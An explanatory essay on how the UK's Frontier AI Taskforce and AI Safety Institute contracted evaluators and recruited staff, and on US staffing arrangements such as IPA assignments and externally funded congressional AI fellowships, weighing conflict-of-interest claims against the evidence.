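A clause like this is sensible for a test that might help someone build a weapon, or that would lose its value if AI companies could train their models on it. It also gives the government a good deal of control over what happens to the work afterwards. ARC Evals had needed OpenAI's permission to publish related research, and an evaluator bound by this clause would probably need the government's.

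The Faculty clause doesn't seem to have been standard. Two months earlier, DSIT had hired the same company for £298,630 to survey AI safeguards, with no special terms, and a later DSIT order to Trail of Bits has none either. Both orders incorporate the government's core terms and a long list of schedules, so they are more detailed than the 2023 form. But none of these order forms expressly gives the supplier a right to publish its findings.

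### Eighteen bids

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute began to buy more of its evaluations through competition. It used a government purchasing system for AI services that lets departments invite registered suppliers to bid. One such tender was for automated tests of what language models know about chemistry and biology. A planning notice on Find a Tender describes a framework worth £19.5 million for work in areas including cyber misuse, persuasion and autonomous systems.

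The best comparison with the 2023 awards is a tender for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. DSIT signed the contract on 1 July 2025, with an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million.

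Rethink Priorities UK won, beating 17 rivals. Less than 18 months earlier, DSIT had awarded Rethink Priorities a contract on the ground that nobody else could do the work. Perhaps officials had judged its abilities correctly in 2024. It may also have had an advantage in 2025 because it had learned from the earlier awards what the institute wanted.

The 18 bids show that DSIT had a real choice of suppliers by 2025. They don't prove that 18 firms could have done this work in 2023. A bid shows only that a supplier wants the work, and the field had grown since then, partly because governments had started paying for evaluations. The choice of suppliers probably widened gradually, so the awards of early 2024 are harder to judge than those made before the summit.

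### What competition would have cost in weeks

The institute's later competitions give a rough idea of the delay that the taskforce avoided. One was for "capture the flag" tests, which measure a model's hacking skills by having it break into a practice system. DSIT awarded this £545,000 contract more than three months after bids closed (DSIT, 2025). Faculty's safeguards survey took eight weeks to get from the bid deadline to the start of work (BidStats, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024), and another DSIT purchase, worth up to £4.5 million, took just over five (DSIT, 2025).

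The last column shows when the winning bidder would have started work if the taskforce had put Faculty's first contract out to competition, bids had closed on 5 September 2023 (the day Faculty actually started), and the rest of the process had taken as long as it did in these three cases.

| Competition | Bids closed | Work began | Gap | Equivalent start in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research services | 12 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 37 days | 12 October |
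| Safeguards survey | 16 September 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 56 days | 31 October |
| Hacking tests | 22 August 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 103 days | 17 December |

The summit opened on 1 November. The supplier would have had less than three weeks to produce something at the fastest of these speeds, and one day at the middle speed. The estimate also understates how long a competition would take, because it leaves out the time officials need to write a specification and suppliers need to prepare bids.

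On the other hand, nobody was rushing to meet a summit in 2024. A £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations appears to have been awarded only 12 days after the bid deadline (Contracts Finder, 2025). At that speed, Faculty's work could have begun on 17 September. The rules also allowed shorter time limits for some types of competition, according to Procurement Portal's *Choosing a procedure under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015*.

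Direct awards therefore saved the taskforce between two weeks and three and a half months, plus the bidding period. That mattered a great deal because the summit was only 19 weeks after Hogarth's appointment. A quick competition for Faculty's contract might have been possible, but it would have taken up much of the time available for the research, and the small team that would have run it was also trying to hire researchers and negotiate access to models.

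The taskforce had less reason to hurry after the summit. By October 2023 it expected a few companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024, so it had reason to want tests ready. But most of the new contracts did not begin until January or February 2024, so it could have held even a fairly slow competition for some of them.

DSIT still makes direct awards. In October 2025 it hired SaferAI, a French organisation, for £63,543 to review the institute's methods of assessing risk. DSIT's only explanation in the notice, *Justification* (2025), was "absence of competition for technical reason". It gave a fuller explanation for choosing Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal, to recruit experts for a report that Bengio was chairing. It cited Mila's concentration of deep learning researchers and the way Bengio had tailored the organisation to his research.

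DSIT has also shown that it can tell the public about contracts sooner without losing much time. In June 2026 it wanted a security contractor, Avella Security, to keep working at the institute without a break. DSIT (2026) published a transparency notice on 16 June and the award notice six days later. In 2023 the notice of Faculty's award appeared on Contracts Finder four weeks after the work had started. The notice for Trail of Bits' two-week contract appeared 18 days after the work had ended, too late for any other firm to ask to do it.

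## Recruiting academics, secondees and staff from AI companies

The Frontier AI Taskforce needed its own staff to decide what to ask of contractors and to judge what they delivered. Between July 2023 and early 2024 it brought in professors, nonprofit staff and employees of AI companies to work alongside civil servants. According to a ministerial statement of September 2023 on the UK Parliament website, a senior official in DSIT oversaw the civil service side. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office.

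### Academics

Yarin Gal, who heads a machine learning group at Oxford, became the taskforce's research director in September 2023 and remained an associate professor at the university. Keeping a university post makes it much easier for a professor to join a taskforce, especially one that Rishi Sunak had not yet made permanent, but the government gets only part of the professor's time. The taskforce did not say how Gal would divide his week or who would pay him.

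David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, had a smaller role, which Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described as consultative. He helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley Park summit. After six months he went back to academic work and AI safety advocacy, as Hogarth announced in February 2024.

Rumman Chowdhury, who joined in October to work on social harms, also ran a nonprofit called Humane Intelligence and held a fellowship at Harvard. By February she too had stepped back, partly to concentrate on her other projects. Of three senior people with outside jobs, two had gone within about six months of the first announcement. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, then joined to lead the work on societal impacts. He had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, so hiring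 from a university did not guarantee distance from the companies.

### The advisory board

The Frontier AI Taskforce named seven initial members of its advisory board on 7 September 2023.

| Member | Main position at the time |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formerly of OpenAI |
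| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, formerly a venture capital investor |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | The Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit and chair of ARIA, a public research funder |

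Three of the seven board members held national security posts. Two were AI researchers, both well known for their concern about catastrophic risks. Stokes-Lampard was there to cover the use of AI in public life, and nobody on the board specialized in discrimination, employment or consumer protection. The board was reasonable for a team that planned to test whether models could help with weapons and hacking, but it had little expertise in the "societal harm" that the taskforce also meant to demonstrate at the summit.

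The terms of the members of the AI Council, an older and separate government panel, had ended. When an MP asked why, the minister Paul Scully said that DSIT would set up a wider group of advisers to make its advice more diverse (Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*). That group was to advise the whole department, so it wouldn't necessarily have broadened the taskforce's own advice.

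Christiano's position was the most awkward, because ARC Evals was still part of his organisation. The taskforce announced his appointment and its partnership with ARC Evals on the same page without explaining the connection or saying whether he would stand aside when the board discussed evaluators. He may have had no say in choosing partners. It would have been hard to find anyone who knew as much about this kind of testing but had no link to ARC, OpenAI or Anthropic.

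### Secondees

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, joined the taskforce on secondment to develop tests of how frontier models affect society. Their nonprofit designs ways for the public to influence new technology. A secondee can bring an organisation's methods into government within weeks and return to the organisation afterwards, which suits a short project. The weakness is that the secondee's employer continues its own work, which can involve the companies being tested. In October 2023 the taskforce's list of recent publications by its team and partners included the nonprofit's work with Anthropic on writing an AI system's principles with public input. Anthropic was one of the companies whose models the taskforce was going to test.

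Britain's AI Safety Institute still uses secondments, and in May 2024 it agreed to create routes for exchanging staff with its Canadian counterpart. A secondee from another government's institute has no commercial employer to return to, but is unlikely to know much that AI companies have kept private.

### Leung, Irving and the pay gap

Jade Leung led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, including safety procedures for its future models, until she left for the taskforce in October 2023. She became chief technology officer of the institute that succeeded it. Perrigo (2024) reports in *Jade Leung* that she took "a big pay cut". She was mainly responsible for designing and overseeing tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. She justified her move by arguing that a public body, outside the organisations that build AI, should make the important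 decisions about it.

Geoffrey Irving was a more important technical hire. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was known for "debate", a proposed method of keeping very capable AI systems honest by having them argue against each other. In July 2023 a potential recruit had told the taskforce that it might get some good people but probably never someone like Irving. Seven months later, Hogarth announced him as a research director. Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024.

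Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because too few senior researchers were helping governments and companies coordinate. He had also become uneasy about his old work, since safety research inside a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer, though he thought the trade-off was often worth it. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured the government job.

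The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in October 2023, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The pay gap is still wide. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some staff call the job a "tour of duty".

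The British government has relaxed its usual hiring rules to recruit technical staff. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* says that they receive a "technical talent allowance" on top of a civil service base salary. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Security vetting is harder to avoid, though not every job requires it. The highest level of clearance usually requires ten years of recent residence in Britain, which would exclude most researchers who have just moved from California.

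### Counting years of experience

To show that recruitment was working, Hogarth used the research team's combined years of frontier AI experience. He introduced this measure a little tentatively in September 2023 ("If this is our metric for state capacity"), but by February 2024 he was calling it the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

The table compares the totals with the number of researchers. The figure of 14 comes from an undated ministerial answer, probably from October 2023, that Parallel Parliament reproduced.

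| Date | Total years | Researchers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 (11 weeks) | Over 50 | Not stated | Unknown |
| October 2023 (18 weeks) | 150 | 14 | About 11 years |
| February 2024 | 168 | 23 | About 7 years |
| May 2024 | Not stated | Over 30 | Unknown |

The department went from one specialist to a research team by the autumn, which is quick for any government. But Hogarth did not define a year of frontier AI experience in any of the three progress reports that used the measure, and the October average of eleven years looks too high. Eleven years earlier was 2012, and Google researchers only published the design behind today's large language models in 2017. Either the total included a lot of earlier machine learning research, or it included part-timers and advisers whom the minister left out of the 14.

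Counts of years of experience can differ even for one person. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning when announcing his appointment, but Irving wrote the same year that he had ten.

After October the number of researchers rose by about nine, but their combined experience rose by only 18 years. Some of that increase didn't come from recruiting, since 14 people who stay in their jobs for three months gain three and a half years of experience between them. The newcomers may have been fairly junior, or the departures of Krueger and Chowdhury may have reduced the total. Four days after Hogarth's report, the AI Safety Institute (2024) gave similar figures of two dozen researchers and over 165 years. Hogarth's May progress report gave the number of researchers but not their total experience.

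The measure had larger gaps than these. A professor who came in one day a week could add as many years to the total as a full-time researcher with the same career. A biologist who knew exactly which step in making a pathogen most novices fail at might add none, although the taskforce needed such a biologist to write a good biological test. The total also did not show whether the team had completed any tests.

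The total also did not show where people had gained their experience. In September 2023 the team already included researchers who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and two of the taskforce's partners, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The quickest way to raise the total was to hire people with long careers at the leading AI companies, but those hires were the most likely to worry people concerned about independence.

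### Christiano's appointment at NIST

The American government gave a more powerful position to Paul Christiano, who had only been an adviser in Britain. On 16 April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Department of Commerce's longer version of the announcement lists his duties as designing and conducting tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that bear on national security, and helping to write guidance on testing and on reducing risks.

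In March, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* had reported that employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's possible appointment. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. NIST built its reputation on careful measurement, and Christiano had said publicly that he saw a substantial chance of AI ending in catastrophe.

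Much of this story depends on people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety | Official announcement |
| Staff members and scientists threatened to resign | At least two anonymous sources |
| NIST rushed him through the hiring process, and staff learned of it only that day | One anonymous source |
| Raimondo chose him herself | Unnamed sources |
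| Somebody resigned because of the appointment | No publicly known case |

VentureBeat described its sources as having direct knowledge of the situation but did not say where they worked. In *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter doubted that the sources were NIST employees and saw little in the article to support its headline. Another thought that a threat to resign was concrete enough to justify the headline. Participants in that forum had an obvious interest in the matter, but the first commenter had a point about the headline. Two sources make it likely that some people at or near NIST objected strongly, but they don't show how many did.

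VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment and published before receiving any. The department's only public response was its announcement of the new leaders, five or six weeks later. Raimondo called them "the best in their fields", and the director of NIST, Laurie Locascio, welcomed their experience. Neither addressed the reported objections or the hiring process. The department does not comment on staffing, so its silence is weak evidence for or against the report.

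Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists partly agreed with both sides. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order had assigned to NIST, and thought quick hiring should be celebrated because the order's deadlines required it. But he understood why scientists used to well-grounded measurement would be apprehensive about a programme to test for hypothetical risks, and said Raimondo should reconsider if good scientists were about to leave. The linguist Emily Bender, who criticised the appointment, also traced it to the executive order. She thought the order itself was the mistake, because it had directed NIST to worry about fantasies.

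If Kaushik and Bender were right about the order, an objection to Christiano was partly an objection to the job, because anyone NIST hired, whatever their beliefs, would have had to test models for dangers that had not yet appeared. Christiano was one of five people named that day. The others came from the Commerce Department, the White House, Stanford and the University of Southern California, and going by their official biographies, none of them had worked at an AI company.

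### What company experience was worth

The strongest reason for hiring people like Irving and Leung is that they know how the companies work and what testing requires. For example, in mid-2023 British officials asked the companies for the weights of their models, the numbers that make up a trained system and its maker's most valuable secret. The companies refused. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the government then dropped the request because its planned tests would work through a chat interface, and that officials privately conceded they should never have asked. Someone who had run such tests inside a company could probably have advised them not to ask, before the request strained the relationship.

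Someone from a company might also have accepted too readily that outsiders don't need the weights. Irving, at least, does not seem to have done so, as he told TIME that the institute would ask for them again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

In his first few days, he used his knowledge to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies were to make at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A civil servant without his background could easily have missed a phrase that sounded strict but required very little.

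The argument for hiring company staff for their contacts is weaker, although in principle a company will open up sooner to a former colleague than to a stranger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Sunak access to their models at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, five months before Leung joined. The institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, before Irving started work. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, Irving attributed the companies' cooperation partly to the possibility of future regulation. Personal connections probably helped in less visible ways. Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that people in the San Francisco Bay Area had been urging their networks to join the taskforce and using up their goodwill with company leaders to promote its work.

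### Divided loyalty

In October 2023 a campaign group investigated the taskforce's members and called it "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government" (The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023)). Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published the findings and warned of undue influence by private interests. The ties made influence possible, but proving it would require a decision that a former employee had swayed in a company's favour, and no such decision is publicly known.

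There is some evidence against favouritism. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its testers recently got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute's chief technology officer used to work at OpenAI. However, the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't check whether it treats every company equally.

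The institute would have a reason to go easy on companies even if none of its staff had ever worked for them, because the companies give it access voluntarily. Officials concluded early that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. Irving told TIME that an institute with no legal power over the companies will almost inevitably want to stay on good terms with them. A ban on former company employees would have deprived the institute of much of its expertise without removing this incentive.

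By 2026, someone could lose a government job in Washington for having worked at a particular AI company. That April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department replaced Burns during onboarding with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. In a letter to the department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman,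 wrote that Burns had lasted four days and that Fall had resigned after three months.

### Narrow outlook

Low pay probably made the British team more uniform in outlook. A government that can offer researchers only a fraction of the going rate will mostly attract people who already believe the work is unusually important. The taskforce's advertisements encouraged this by seeking engineers who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work", according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Recruiting through friends in the field would have had the same effect. Such recruits may work harder and be more difficult for a company to win over, but they are less likely to ask whether the team is testing for the right things.

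Irving's account is the best evidence that company experience narrows a researcher's view. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls that when he left DeepMind he thought he was largely giving up technical safety research, because most of the work worth doing belonged inside the companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks the companies' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of what they are well placed to do and partly because of "a dose of groupthink".

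Irving was writing about which research to pursue, and did not suggest that the habit had distorted any test. But he noticed the habit only after some time in government, and most of his colleagues from the companies have not published similar accounts of their own assumptions. He now wants many more research groups outside the companies, and is leaving the institute to start one.

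## Using staff whose salaries outside funders pay

An agency that can't match company pay can sometimes let another organisation pay instead. In the United States, universities, nonprofits and foundations pay people to work full-time in federal agencies and congressional offices, often for a year or more. By 2023 some of these people were working on AI, with money from Open Philanthropy or technology companies. Most worked on policy and did not test models, but policy work can affect whether a government tests models and what it tests them for.

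### How an agency borrows someone

Federal agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management, describes the process:

1. The agency checks that the expert's employer is eligible. Universities and state, local and tribal governments are. A nonprofit needs certification from a federal agency, which is permanent and which other agencies can accept.
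2. The expert must have worked for that employer in a career position for at least 90 days, and must agree to the assignment.
3. The agency and the employer sign a written agreement. It covers the expert's duties, the goals of the assignment, who pays, and the expert's right to return to the old job or a comparable one. OPM does not have to approve the agreement or receive a copy.
4. The two sides choose between an appointment and a detail. An appointment makes the expert a temporary federal employee. On a detail, the expert stays on the home employer's staff, and the agency may reimburse all, some or none of the cost.
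5. The assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by another two. It ends immediately if the expert leaves the home employer.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, does not include companies among the employers eligible to lend staff to federal agencies. A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its main functions is to provide services such as advice, research or education to governments or universities.

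A borrowed expert can lead a project and assign work to federal staff, but can't appraise or discipline them. OPM advises that the side that benefits more from the assignment should bear more of the cost. Taken literally, this implies that the home employer benefits more whenever the agency pays nothing, but OPM allows exceptions when one side can't afford its share.

Federal conflict-of-interest laws apply to the experts throughout. Among other things, experts may not take part in a matter in which they, their close family or their home employer have a financial interest, and may not accept outside pay for government work. The ban on outside pay presumably applies only to money beyond the agreed salary, because the U.S. Code expressly allows details without reimbursement, in which an expert can stay on a university's payroll.

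These laws deal with the home employer's finances and barely cover its donors. Someone on loan from a think tank would have to stay out of a decision to give it a contract. But a foundation that funds the think tank is not a party to the agreement, and wanting the government to adopt a particular policy is not a financial interest. None of the criminal laws on OPM's list clearly stops an expert from writing AI policy while a donor with strong views on AI funds their employer. An agency's own standards of conduct may be stricter.

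### Congressional fellowships rest on different rules

Press accounts often treat fellowships in Congress as part of the same system. In a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) wrote that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Lazzaro (2023) repeated this a few days later in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

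It appears to be wrong. The Act's definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch, the courts and some legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but does not mention the offices of senators, representatives or committees. OPM can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but the two ethics committees cite their own chambers' rules when they explain why fellowships are allowed.

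Both chambers ban private funding of official work. The commission that proposed the House ban in 1977 concluded that no company or other private party should pay for the House's official business, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). Fellowships are an exception because they count as education, so a programme must mainly benefit the fellow and not the office. That description fits poorly when an office takes on an AI specialist because nobody else there understands AI.

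The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* sets out the Senate's version of the exception. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | IPA assignment | Senate fellowship | House fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Act of 1970 | Senate Rules 38 and 41 | Exception to the House ban on private support |
| Who pays | Home employer, agency or both | Outside sponsor | Outside sponsor |
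| Off-limits work | Matters in which the expert or the home employer has a financial interest | Issues related to the funder's interests | Duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly |
| Record of pay | Agreement held by the agency | Public reports of the source and amount | No public report required |

The congressional rules are stricter about what a fellow may work on. The House manual gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a drug company, keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her help, but she may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

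One version of the Senate committee's restriction applies when most of the money comes from a single company, individual or industry, and the other applies to any outside organisation that funds a fellowship. The difference matters for a foundation, which has interests but is not a company or an industry.

### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds for policy jobs and pays them while they work in government offices or think tanks. It grew out of a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, which provided $2,869,940 for the first group of 15 fellows in 2022. According to Open Philanthropy, some of the money went directly to fellows and some to their hosts.

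Ten of the 15 went to think tanks and other nonprofits. None went to NIST, but three went to other federal agencies: the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The other two worked in the Senate, one for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for a subcommittee on space and science.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, explained the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for a placement of one or two years. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot didn't want to pay much more because he wanted people who would stay in public service on a government salary.

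This aim is hard to reconcile with the IPA. OPM tells agencies not to use the programme to help people change careers, and not to offer permanent appointments to people on assignment. A newly recruited fellow might also have trouble meeting the 90-day requirement. If Horizon placed its agency fellows under the IPA, as Bordelon implied, their agreements should show how it dealt with these rules. Congressional offices are freer to keep fellows, and the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

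By October 2023 Horizon had fellows in some of the offices most involved in AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for help with that legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also at the House Science Committee, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks including RAND. RAND also received research grants from Open Philanthropy.

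### "That is a conflict of interest"

Bordelon's investigation presented the fellows as part of a network that Open Philanthropy was using to direct Washington's attention to the long-term dangers of AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared this would distract Congress from current problems such as bias and misinformation. She also thought a licensing system would protect the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from competition.

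Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called Horizon's placements a conflict of interest and described them as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress." He said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and that its fellows disagreed about those risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He called it "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were acting for financial gain.

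Levine's answer addresses only half of Stretton's objection, because a foundation can have an interest in a law without making money from it. Open Philanthropy openly wanted the government to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Stretton blurred this policy interest with a financial one when he spoke of the AI industry. Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, told Politico that he would give any returns from his Anthropic investment to philanthropy.

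The evidence on screening is mixed. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page did not include the language about shared interests. Even without screening, a fellowship in AI and biosecurity policy would probably attract many people who already worried about catastrophes.

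Horizon's management was more independent than its funding. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. He told the Chronicle that Horizon had other donors, needed to find more, and would turn down anyone who wanted to buy a policy outcome. But Good Ventures, another nonprofit run by Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

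The fellows' actual work is harder to establish. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. At the Senate Commerce Committee, the fellow worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan. These offices had an incentive to play down their fellows' influence, but Bordelon did not identify any provision that a fellow had written to benefit a donor or company.

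The Examiner found closer links to restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy that many effective altruists favour. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. But many people outside effective altruism also favour these controls for national security reasons. The Examiner counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

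David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more modest demand than Stretton. He wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from, which would not have required proof that any fellow had acted improperly. He suspected that paying them through Horizon served to hide the link to Open Philanthropy.

### Fellows whom technology companies help to pay

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government since 1973. In 2023, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies helped fund a group of AI fellows whom AAAS placed in Senate offices.

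The conflict is easier to see here than in Horizon's case, because these companies sell AI and new laws could cost them money. The Senate's restriction would still apply if the companies pooled their contributions, because it covers money that comes mainly from one industry. A strict reading would bar a fellow paid mainly with technology companies' money from working on AI regulation. If most of the money came from elsewhere, only the broader version of the restriction would apply. Even if an intermediary such as AAAS keeps the companies away from the choice of fellows and their daily work, the companies still have an interest in the subject.

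The Senate has enforced its rules poorly. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared AAAS's directory of former fellows with the forms on file. Only 30% of the 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 had both required forms, though the rate had risen to 50% by 2017–18. Some fellows named AAAS as their sponsor when a partner organisation was paying them.

POGO also found that fellows could fill in the form correctly without disclosing who funded the nonprofit that paid them. One nonprofit, which its fellows properly named as their source of pay, was collecting money from Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. The rules did not require anyone to list those donors. Similarly, the public would not have learned about Open Philanthropy's funding from a form that named Horizon.

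In one of POGO's cases, the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to a fellow who worked on a Senate energy bill. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that became part of the bill, and it later endorsed the bill. POGO thought the arrangement appeared to break the Senate's rules, but did not accuse the society of using the fellow to manipulate the legislation.

POGO was itself paying two congressional fellows at the time. It published their pay, had them promise not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and limited its contact with them to employment matters. Horizon could fairly easily have published its fellows' pay and limited its contact with them in the same way. The promise would have been much harder to copy, because avoiding anything that interested Open Philanthropy would have ruled out most AI policy.

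### Senator Cruz's four letters

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department about their use of the IPA. He gave them until 15 July to reply.

In his letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz asked who had done the work required by President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. In April the White House announced that they had finished everything due within 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suggested that outside organisations might have supplied and paid for the staff.

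This was a weak inference. Cruz acknowledged in his letter that agencies could also have paused other projects or given existing employees more work. He named Paul Christiano as an official with close ties to the leading companies, but the evidence he gave was Christiano's former job at OpenAI, which had nothing to do with the IPA.

*Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the inquiry, suggested that agencies might be using the Act to hire employees of big technology companies. The Act doesn't allow companies to lend staff. Money from a company or its founder could reach a federal official's salary only through an eligible organisation, such as a university or a nonprofit. Cruz relied on a newspaper report for his claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the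 Departments of Defense and Commerce.

Cruz's complaint about secrecy was stronger. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, had praised the programme's flexibility in 2022 but found that OPM "does not know how often the program is being used", as Axios' *Scoop* recalled. Cruz asked Commerce to name everyone working there under the IPA and similar programmes, describe their work on AI and hand over the written agreements. These requests were sensible because the agreements state who pays, which nobody can tell from a list of an employer's donors.

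### Ben Buchanan's salary

Documents about one of these assignments became public in April 2026. The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records on Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and reported on them in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

Buchanan had been a senior staff member at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in March 2021 and brought Buchanan in under the IPA. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. These facts alone could easily have led someone to conclude that Moskovitz was paying a White House adviser.

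According to the records, Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Taxpayers bore the cost, and the university in effect ran the payroll. This one case doesn't establish who paid for other assignments, but it shows that a salary paid by an outside employer is not necessarily funded by a donor.

Reimbursement did not remove Buchanan's other ties. He came from a centre that depended on one foundation, and the centre's founder was the official who hired him. The Examiner noted that Buchanan had helped to restrict chip exports to China and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Anthropic's support for the policy is poor evidence that anyone adopted it on the company's behalf. The Examiner itself cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with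 them.

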